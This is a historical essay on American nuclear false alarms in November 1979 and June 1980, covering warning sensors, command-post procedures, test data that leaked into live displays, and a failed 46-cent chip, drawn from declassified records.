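# Judging Attack Size in Nuclear False Alarms: 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

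## How a missile warning becomes a judgment that an attack is real

A nuclear false alarm is a warning of missile attack from a country's own detection system when no attack is under way. In the four best-known cases, American officers dealt with false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980, a Soviet officer in September 1983, and Russian commanders in January 1995. Each time, people had minutes to decide whether the threat on their displays was real, and none of them launched a nuclear strike in response. The popular explanation is that they doubted the warnings because no sensible enemy would have launched so few missiles, or launched them in that way.

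Military planners use the term "attack assessment" for judging, once a warning has come in, whether an attack is real, how large it is and what its targets are. Charles Bowsher, then head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that the American system was meant to give timely and unambiguous warning and to report the "size and intent" of an attack so that leaders could choose a response. Sensors can count missiles but can't measure intent, so somebody has to infer it from the number of missiles, where they came from and where they seem to be going. A plausibility check means asking whether a displayed attack looks like one an adversary would launch. How much an officer has to rely on that check depends on what else the officer can consult and how many minutes remain.

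### What the sensors detect, and when

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer to its target and arrive much sooner.

The first American sensors to register either kind should be the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust. The United States began to deploy them around 1970. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) described how they work in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds and sweeps a line of some 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the earth. Onboard electronics discard the slowly varying background and send down only signals above a set threshold. Software then compares each bright spot with the same patch of ground ten seconds earlier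 and later, because a missile will usually have moved and a natural source mostly will not. The detectors work at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. This absorption dims sunlight reflected from low clouds, but it also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, so the satellites miss roughly the first minute of flight.

Radars on the ground come in later and work on a different principle. They bounce radio waves off the missile or warhead itself and follow its path. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of two senators who investigated the June 1980 alarms, set out the order in which a combined Soviet attack should have appeared:

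- The satellites detect both ICBMs and SLBMs shortly after launch.
- Pave Paws, a radar system covering the seas off the east and west coasts, picks up the SLBMs within minutes.
- The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of large radars, picks up the ICBMs several minutes after that.
- A further radar, PARCS, tracks the ICBMs in the last phase of their flight.

The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, gives warning times for these stages in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning against an ICBM attack and BMEWS about 15. An early radar system gave three to seven minutes against missiles from submarines close to the North American coast. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security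 adviser, to report an SLBM launch off Oregon. The report was false, but the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

A second difficulty is that SLBMs could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts before the ICBMs arrived, as Hart and Goldwater pointed out. The warning system might therefore work at full strength for far less than half an hour.

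Engineers call the use of two physical signals dual phenomenology, and it is the system's main protection against error. A 1970s study by the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of simultaneous, matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019), which published the study, noted that later analysts were less certain. A good reason for doubt is that even excellent sensors are no longer independent once their data enter a shared computer or communications line, and a fault beyond that point can make a display show missiles that no sensor has detected.

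### Four command posts and three kinds of conference

Four American command posts evaluated warnings around 1980. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was responsible for judging whether the continent was under attack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

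Only NORAD received data from every sensor. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and Pave Paws also sent data directly to the other three posts, so duty officers there had two displays of any SLBM attack, one calculated by their own computers from the sensor data and one sent by NORAD. BMEWS and the remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other posts.

Comparing two displays provides a quick check, since an attack that appears on only one is suspect. But Bowsher testified that NORAD's computers and those of the other posts did not process data identically and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, and about half of the differences remained five years later. A mismatch could therefore mean either a fault or a real launch that two programs had handled differently.

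When something ambiguous appeared, the four posts held a formal conference at one of three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared their data until the commander of NORAD judged whether it indicated a threat. If a threat remained possible, senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, which could lead to early steps to protect the forces. The president joined at the last level, the missile attack conference.

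Conferences at the lowest level were frequent. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Conferences on possible threats therefore went from about one every five days in 1979 to about one every two and a half days in early 1980.

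Most routine conferences resulted from the sensitivity of the satellites, which compared what they detected with the known infrared signatures of Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can look similar, but if the military set the system to ignore more of them, it risked missing a launch. Some routine conferences had other causes, such as an operator moving or reconfiguring a sensor. All 3,703 routine conferences in those eighteen months followed either a real physical signal or a change of that kind. Separately, faulty computers and communications equipment produced false messages. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these messages before June 1980.

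Very few warnings led to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater listed four in 1979 and 1980. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 each led to one. Another followed the supposed SLBM off Oregon, when a radar tracking an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit generated a false report of launch and impact. The fourth followed a Soviet training launch in March 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified papers, treats that entry as a mistake.

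Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference in response to a warning. Records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that Carter and senior officials had dialled into a simulated one, organised by the Joint Chiefs, on 6 October 1977.

An officer on duty in 1979 had good reason to expect the next odd signal to be harmless. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote in a memorandum after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him. The National Security Archive has published the memorandum.

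At the time, SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack, without waiting for a conference to finish. An alert sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Parked bombers are easy to destroy, and crews can shut the engines down again, but no one can recall an ICBM after launch.

### Launch under attack

A country that plans to retaliate only after absorbing a first strike will know the attack is real because warheads will have exploded. Launch under attack requires a decision before that proof exists. The Joint Chiefs defined it as executing the war plan after tactical warning of a nuclear attack on the United States and before the first impact. Officials often used "launch on warning" for the same thing. According to the National Security Archive, planners wrote a launch-under-attack option into the American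 nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before the November alarm.

The idea of launching missiles before incoming warheads arrive came from worry about the Minuteman, the American ICBM. As Soviet missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, planners feared that a surprise attack could destroy the Minutemen in their silos. Harold Brown, later Carter's secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the prospect of finding the silos already empty would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive" to Moscow. On this view, having the option helps deter an attack even if no president would choose it.

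A president would have little time to launch US missiles before an attack landed. A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes from an incoming missile's 30-minute flight, along with another minute before satellites could detect it, leaves about 22 minutes to check the data, hold the conferences, find the president and explain the choices. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recalled in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that President Carter's staff expected the president to have only three to seven minutes to decide.

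Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) left even less time to judge a warning. A 1981 Pentagon report considered a case in which Soviet SLBMs struck American command and communications systems three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. It found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order in that time.

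People inside the government also objected. When Odom read the new war plan in the autumn of 1979, he thought the sensors and computers were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the Minutemen had begun, and he wanted the option cancelled. A year earlier, Defense Department analysts had complained that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but should not have to. The RAND paper favoured having the capability and proposed renaming it "launch under attack assessment". It called for more authoritative information than a satellite's report of rocket exhaust, and asked what an attack would have to look like, and how confident officers would have to be, before anybody considered launching.

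The argument for launching early is that a country will otherwise lose its missiles, but a handful of incoming warheads cannot destroy a thousand silos. A small attack, even if real, therefore gives much less reason to hurry, unless it targets the command posts. An officer who sees five missiles can recommend waiting without being certain that the warning is false.

### The Soviet and Russian counterpart

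The Soviet Union built the same two layers, with different strengths. Its Oko ("eye") satellites followed long elliptical orbits that took them some 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. Forden and colleagues explain that from there, the satellites' line of sight grazed the edge of the earth above the American missile fields, so a rising missile appeared against black space instead of sunlit cloud. Nine satellites took turns watching the ICBM fields of the continental United States, but they could not cover the oceans where American submarines patrolled.

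The second layer was a ring of radars near the border. Radars alone gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30. An SLBM from the Atlantic could reach Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected it. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, notes that the radars also measured trajectories better than the satellites, which helped estimate the scale of an attack.

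Oko satellites did little processing in orbit. They sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow, where computers and duty officers analysed them. Warnings went from there through the command centres of the early-warning forces and the air defence forces to the General Staff, the top of the military command. A portable terminal, usually called the nuclear briefcase, came into use in the 1980s to connect the country's leader with the General Staff in an emergency.

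Analysts still disagree about how much this system depended on warning. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists launch on warning as one of three standard types of nuclear strike, with the decision based on early-warning data. Podvig thinks early warning had a rather limited role in Soviet and Russian nuclear operations. He infers from what the military built that the system had to detect a massive attack but didn't need to detect isolated launches. He also says that with so little time the procedures had to be "almost automatic", which leaves hardly any room for catching an error. There is no public Soviet record comparable to the American conference counts, and Forden and colleagues reported that some Russians still denied in 2000 that any false alarm had taken place.

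### Four questions to ask of a warning

People judging a missile warning, in Colorado or at Serpukhov-15, can consider the size and pattern of the reported attack, whether other evidence corroborates it, and the political context. These are different kinds of evidence, but accounts of the famous alarms tend not to distinguish them.

Size is the number of missiles that the warning system reports. When the system falsely reported an SLBM off Oregon, the size was one. It is hard to see what an enemy would gain by firing one missile at a country with a thousand Minutemen, so the size was evidence against the report, though more missiles could still have followed.

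Pattern means how the reported missiles are arranged by time, launch point, type and target, and whether that arrangement makes sense. In March 1980, four Soviet SLBMs were launched from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the national security adviser that launches from there were not unusual, which was a reason for less concern. But one missile's threat fan, the area where it might land given its known path so far, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The direction of that missile alarmed NORAD more than the number of missiles did.

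Corroboration is agreement from a separate source, especially raw data from sensors that detect a different physical signal. In October 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The moon reflects radio waves but has no rocket exhaust, so an infrared satellite, if one had been on watch, would not have detected a launch.

Political context is what an officer knows about the world from sources other than the warning system. The same display would have been more credible during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in a quiet week, because nuclear war was always more likely to grow out of a confrontation than to start without one. But tension also affects how officers interpret the display. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have reacted more drastically to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 if relations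 with Moscow had been in serious crisis.

A plausibility check compares the size and pattern of the displayed attack with an idea of what the enemy would do. If that idea is wrong, both comparisons can fail together. Corroboration requires a second instrument but no theory about the enemy, though it takes time. When satellites give the first report of an ICBM attack, the BMEWS radars cannot confirm or contradict it for another 10 to 15 minutes, and the number of missiles is on the screen throughout that time.

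## A false attack of believable size: the NORAD alarm of November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the warning displays in Cheyenne Mountain showed a massive Soviet attack heading for North America. The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the display had shown over 200 submarine-launched ballistic missiles in flight. The missiles came from a simulation that had leaked into the live warning system.

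This attack looked real by the standard of the plausibility check. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a combined strike on the American command system and nuclear forces, in a recognisable pattern. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) lists the apparent targets as command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The new launch-under-attack option was meant for this kind of attack. An apparent attack by 1,400 missiles gave an officer reason to hurry, whereas one by five missiles would have given reason to wait.

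The false attack resembled a real one because it came from exercise data, meaning simulated attack data made for tests or training. Such data are useful only if they look like the attack that the staff expect. The people who write a scenario and the people who read the display usually share one idea of a Soviet first strike. A scenario that leaks into the live system will therefore tend to pass any check of size and pattern based on that idea, whether an officer or a model trained on exercise data applies it.

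### The first six minutes

NORAD's computers automatically passed the false attack on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright points out that it didn't look like a local glitch, since NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie all had it on their screens. But these displays were all repeating one message from Cheyenne Mountain, so their agreement was not additional evidence of an attack.

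Brown's memorandum gives the official account of what followed. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds of the first alert, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute.

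The speed came from the direct feeds that SAC and the Pentagon had from the satellites and coastal radars. Brown reported that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working normally and had detected no SLBMs.

This was quicker than ordinary corroboration because an officer at SAC that morning didn't need to wait for a radar to make a new observation. If NORAD's display showed a missile, some sensor should already have reported it, and the officer could check the direct feed to see whether one had. That comparison can expose a fault in the computers between sensor and screen within seconds, but not a fault in the sensor itself.

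The false attack included SLBMs as well as ICBMs, which also helped the officers check whether it was real. It was too early for the BMEWS radars to have detected real ICBMs, so the lack of detections didn't show that the alarm was false. But the coastal radars should soon have detected any SLBMs fired from nearby. If the scenario had contained only ICBMs, the officers would have had to rely on the satellites alone.

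Travaglini (2023), in *Epic Incidents of History*, a conference talk on the technical failure, reports that the test data did not match the actual time of day. This is a different kind of clue, a flaw in the attack's pattern that can be noticed without a theory of Soviet strategy.

Brown wrote that the conference had judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. Nobody called a missile attack conference.

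By then NORAD had alerted its interceptor force, and according to the National Security Archive ten fighters had taken off immediately. So had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a modified Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, without Carter or Brown on board. In Travaglini's account, planes had orders only to prepare for launch, and some took off because of patchy communications. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon was revising the procedures for launching both the fighters and the command post.

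### How test data reached the live display

NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and "training tape" is still the usual name for the incident. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. The tape involved was for testing computers, and there is no evidence that anyone deliberately sent its contents to the live system.

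Travaglini reconstructs the sequence step by step:

- Officers were preparing for a test later that day. They tried to feed data labelled as a test into NORAD's communications computers through a device called the Message Generator Recorder, as they had done regularly since 1978. This time the device failed to connect properly.
- They tried a second tape, whose data carried no test label. They had used it before to show that unlabelled data would override labelled data inside the system.
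- The equipment behaved ambiguously, and the officers did not believe that it had connected. The device transmitted the data anyway, apparently without anyone starting the transmission by hand.
- At about the same time, a circuit carrying satellite data through Buckley, an Air Force base in Colorado, faltered briefly. The device happened to have a connection to the backup route.
- The last signal from Buckley had carried the number 001, and the test scenario began with 002. The numbering gave the computer no reason to reject it.

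GAO explained that NORAD ran two communications computers, one for live data and one as a backup. Travaglini says both were processing the same data during this work, so the backup did not protect against the false messages.

A review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents spent four months on the fault. In a March 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that tests could not replicate the "precise mode of failure" of the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Exact accounts of the leak, including Travaglini's, are therefore only the best available reconstructions.

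### Two more leaks in March 1980

Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not recur because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system again without advance coordination and a warning to everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had reached NORAD as real data twice more, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both leaks.

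On 5 March, technicians were running simulations at the western Pave Paws radar, which was not yet in service, while a NORAD general monitored the test. The first two runs succeeded, but in the third the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, which opened a missile display conference a minute later.

The second leak came the next day, during a joint test of a warning satellite with NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. An operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator, but William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that the instruction from Buckley had been wrong. NORAD held another missile display conference, and no forces reacted on either day.

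Staff recognised both errors immediately. Before the 6 March test, the organisers had briefed all users 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and opened a voice line between the command posts. Everyone watching knew that a false attack might appear, and that knowledge was much better evidence of an error than any judgement about what Moscow might do. Brown's remedy implies that the people at the displays in November had received no such warning.

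The leak of 5 March is a weaker comparison, because a single target from a radar not yet in service would have looked doubtful anyway. Advance notice is also risky, because officers would be inclined to dismiss a real launch that took place during an announced test.

### Where the accounts disagree

According to the headline of a 2020 National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but as the time when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. It adds that the test data flowed for three minutes. The foundation's version fits the other evidence far better. If NORAD had confirmed an attack at the eighth minute, a missile attack conference should have followed, and none did. The word "no" may have been left out of the headline by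 mistake. The gap between Brown's six minutes and the foundation's eight might be the time between the conference's judgement and NORAD's formal report, but that is a guess.

Accounts also differ on how far the display fooled NORAD's staff. The National Security Archive summarises a briefing in which NORAD officers told Senator Hart that, almost from the outset, they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. Brown's account was less flattering to them. The two accounts are compatible if "almost from the outset" means after the first minute.

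How the nuclear forces responded is less certain, because accounts differ. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert. Forden says the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Wright says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), in an article for the Arms Control Association, says the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert".

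Forden's version is compatible with Brown's, since a launch centre can receive a warning without being ordered to act on it. Wright's and Kimball's versions contradict Brown's. Brown had the official reports, but he also had a reason to reassure. The same memorandum lists points to stress if Congress, the press or allies asked questions, and the first is that the strategic nuclear forces were never activated. Another reason to be cautious about his denial is that, by June 1980, SAC had standing instructions to alert bomber crews on any sign of attack. If these already applied in November 1979, either the officer held back because the direct feeds showed nothing, or some crews did go to their aircraft.

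The sources also disagree about whether the president was notified. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a Space Force base, says that command centres notified him. This is probably wrong. Travaglini says that nobody did, and in a press report of the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defence officials explained that the alert was "insufficiently urgent" to justify telling top officials.

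### The telephone call at 3 a.m.

The best-known story about the alarm concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski told it to Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff. Gates published it in 1996, and the National Security Archive reprints the passage. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. Convinced that the United States had to hit back, Brzezinski told Odom to confirm that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes, and waited for a second call before contacting the president. In that call Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. Gates attributed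 the alarm to exercise tapes.

The Archive's 2012 collection and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) both date the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball describes it in almost the same words but dates it to 3 June 1980. UPI (2019) puts the whole November alarm at 3 a.m., but Forden says the displays lit up shortly before 9 a.m., and the press report from the time also places it in the morning.

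Three real alarms could have contributed something to the story:

| Episode | Time | Missiles reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's account | 3 a.m. | 250, then 2,200 | Exercise tapes |
| 3 October 1979 | 4 a.m. | 1 | Radar tracking an old rocket body |
| 9 November 1979 | Shortly before 9 a.m. | About 1,400 | Test data |
| 3 June 1980 | 2:26 a.m. | 2, then 200 | Failed chip |

None of them matches every detail. The exercise tapes point to November. The hour and the sudden jump in numbers fit June better, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) mentions a threat assessment conference early on the morning of the June alarm. Odom listened to that conference and called it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. In October there was a documented call to Odom before dawn, but none to Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski about the call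 afterwards in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), remarking that the switchboard could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly.

Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two or three alarms into one. If a single call took place as described, June is the more likely date, because a 3 a.m. call is very hard to reconcile with the November alarm, which began nearly six hours later in the day.

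Whatever its date, the story shows how the size of a reported attack can discourage caution. Brzezinski did not take the rise from 250 missiles to 2,200 as a reason to doubt the report, and he was about to call the president when he learned that the other sensors had detected nothing.

### Brown's reassurance and Sagan's reply

In a one-sentence summary of Brown's memorandum, Brzezinski told Carter that Brown considered the system "vindicated" because it had contained and corrected human and technical errors. Brown himself had written of "considerable reassurance" and called the episode a freak incident that had severely stressed the warning procedures. He thought that the redundant warning paths had given people the basis for a correct decision and that the people had used good judgement. He also acknowledged that the 427M still had bugs and that the incident caused him "real concern".

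The events of the first minute support much of this. The direct feeds existed for this purpose, and they worked. Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems. He argued that the 1979 alarm could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same moment, or if relations with Moscow had been in serious crisis.

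The false alarm was unlikely to coincide with real launches. At the 1979 rate of 78 conferences a year on possible threats, the chance of one beginning within a given six-minute period is 78 × 6 ÷ 525,600, or about one in 1,100. A real launch would also have had to resemble the false one to mislead anyone for long. A launch of four SLBMs, like the Soviet training launch of March 1980, would hardly have confirmed a display of more than 200, but it would have taken away the officers' simplest argument, that working sensors had detected nothing.

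A political crisis is the more serious possibility because it can last for weeks, so an alarm could easily occur during one. Wright thinks that low tension between Washington and Moscow made officers sceptical in November 1979, but the Archive describes relations as already difficult, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. The direct feeds would also have shown no missiles in a crisis, but officers might have taken more action before checking them.

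Sagan's deeper complaint was that defence officials blamed a cheap part or a person with the wrong tape because they were reluctant to admit faults in the design of the command system. The history of the test computer supports his view. NORAD had asked for a separate machine on which to develop and test software, in 1974 by Travaglini's account, but the request was refused for lack of money, so testing went ahead on part of the live system. That budget decision, made years earlier, created the danger that the officers faced on 9 November.

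The diplomatic aftermath also suggests more interest in defending the system than in examining it. In a message published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Carter that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department adviser troubled by complacency about such alerts, disagreed. In his memorandum, also in the Archive's collection, he asked whether Washington would not be concerned if a similar Soviet alert had sent a dozen planes into the air.

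After the alarm, NORAD got its separate computer. GAO put the cost of the off-site test facility at $16 million and described it as functionally equivalent to the 427M system in the mountain. NORAD could use it to run even heavy stress tests of its software away from the live displays. According to Hart and Goldwater, the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the facility began operating on 29 September 1980. GAO expected it to prevent another alarm like November's. It could not have prevented the alarm of 3 June 1980, because that one involved no test data; a failed chip in NORAD's communications equipment made missiles appear on the screens at SAC.

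## Numbers without a pattern: the failed chip of June 1980

NORAD's main computers sent their results to a smaller computer, the communications multiplexer, which put them into message form and sent them to the command posts at SAC, the Pentagon, Fort Ritchie and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. To check that the lines were open, NORAD sent messages continuously, even when it had nothing to report. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of SLBMs and ICBMs would go.

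In the early summer of 1980 an integrated circuit in the multiplexer began to fail. It randomly turned some of the zeros into twos, which the command posts' displays showed as missiles. A space that should have read 000 could go out as 002 or 200. The twos also went to random posts and appeared in random spaces. The suspect chip was a 74175, a standard part that holds four binary digits, and the National Security Archive gives its price as 46 cents. In binary, zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so one wrong digit can turn a zero into a two, which probably explains why the fault produced twos.

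NORAD's own screens showed no false missiles. They received information by a different route, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Harold Brown to President Carter dated 7 June. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other posts. GAO blamed "insufficient software checks" of outgoing warning messages, but the format of the line check mattered just as much. If it had been an ordinary test message, the same broken chip would only have garbled some text.

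### What the displays showed

The fault first occurred on 28 May, when false counts appeared at SAC and Fort Ritchie for a few seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Longer episodes followed on 3 and 6 June.

| Date | Time after first false display | Command post | Missiles displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Start | SAC | 2,020, for six seconds |
| 28 May | Nearly the same time | Fort Ritchie | 9,000 |
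| 3 June | Start | SAC | 2 SLBMs |
| 3 June | 18 seconds | SAC | 200 SLBMs |
| 3 June | 6 minutes | SAC | 2,020 ICBMs |
| 3 June | 12 minutes | Pentagon | 200 SLBMs |
| 3 June | Shortly after 14 minutes | Probably the Pentagon | 220 ICBMs, all supposedly landed already |
| 6 June | Start | SAC | 2,000 ICBMs |
| 6 June | A few seconds | Pentagon | 6 |
| 6 June | A few seconds | Fort Ritchie | 2,020 |

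Random twos account for most of these numbers, but not obviously for the 6 or the 9,000, which the official explanations don't address.

The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. By Hart and Goldwater's account, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which told them it had no indication of a launch. Within two minutes of the first false display, SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. When the display cleared, SAC's commander told the crews to shut down the engines but stay in the aircraft. Then the 2,020 ICBMs appeared on SAC's display, followed by the 200 SLBMs on the Pentagon's, and the Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference.

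NORAD assessed the data as false about a minute later, and Hart and Goldwater report that all four command posts were sure the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference ten minutes after opening the call. The senators describe this as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. That reading is generous because calling such a conference sets military forces in motion.

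The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post that night because the duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, according to the fuller text of the Department of Defense memorandum. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the reasons for the launch "remain mysterious". The launch order came about three minutes before NORAD's formal statement that there was no attack. The crew needed about seven minutes to get airborne, so the plane took off after the warning had been declared false, and it stayed up for several hours. At Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the SLBMs had by then disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

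The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the appropriate people had recognised that the indication was false within two or three minutes. By that estimate, they knew about the error for about half an hour before the last forces stood down.

To find the faulty part, NORAD then set up its computers as they had been on 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura 1980), records that SAC sounded its klaxon two minutes after the first false count, and the crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. A White House memorandum written that day notes that the president's airborne command post did not move. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference, NORAD stated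 that it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference closed about four minutes after the alarm began. False counts continued for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert in the seventeenth minute.

Brown defended SAC's quick reaction. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so crews had to respond to any missile warning, however unlikely. Hart and Goldwater also thought the reaction was prudent, and pointed out that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before sending bombers on a nuclear mission.

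This defence is good for 3 June but weaker for 6 June, because the same fault had caused an alert three days earlier and NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The precaution also carried the risk that Soviet duty officers might see signs of an American alert and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction. Journalists asked Pentagon officials about this possibility. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed defence official who would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

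### Three reasons for disbelief

Air Force personnel gave the senators' investigators three reasons why the command posts had rejected the data within minutes, and none was that the reported attack was the wrong size. The sensors had detected no missiles, the display did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce, and the command posts were receiving significantly different indications.

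Two hundred SLBMs was a plausible number. The simulated attack of November 1979, written to resemble a real one, had included slightly more. An attack with only two SLBMs would have been strange, but that count lasted only 18 seconds and could have been the start of a large attack. The later ICBM counts were easier to doubt. The Soviet Union had declared 1,398 ICBM launchers in data exchanged for the SALT II arms control treaty in June 1979, so a display of 2,020 ICBMs showed more than it was known to have. That objection was sound, but no one could have raised it for the first six minutes, and by then SAC's crews had already gone to their aircraft and started the engines.

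The lack of any sensor detection was the strongest evidence against an attack. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, sensor indications appeared on the same display boards as the computer's output, so duty officers could see from the beginning that the warning was probably false. This evidence was nearly conclusive for SLBMs, because SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and Pave Paws. SAC's display attributed the 2,020 ICBMs to BMEWS, which reported only to NORAD, but the satellites should have detected that many launches first.

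The pattern of the numbers was weak evidence of a false alarm at first but became very strong. After 18 seconds, an officer had seen only a small number followed by a large one, which a coordinated attack might produce. Within a quarter of an hour, the SLBMs had disappeared from SAC's display and others had appeared at the Pentagon. Radar had supposedly detected 2,020 ICBMs, but no satellite had detected their launch. Then 220 ICBMs were supposed to have landed less than ten minutes after the first ones appeared, although BMEWS normally gave about 15 minutes of warning and the four command posts were still in contact with one another.

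An officer could reject this sequence knowing only how long missiles take to fly and which sensor detects them first. The same knowledge had cast doubt on a false report two years earlier. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS radar system. PARCS is one of the last sensors to detect an incoming missile, so a PARCS report with no earlier warning from other sensors was very unlikely to mean an attack. An enemy can choose an unexpected number of missiles or an unexpected target, but would find it much harder to get missiles as far as PARCS without any earlier sensor detecting them.

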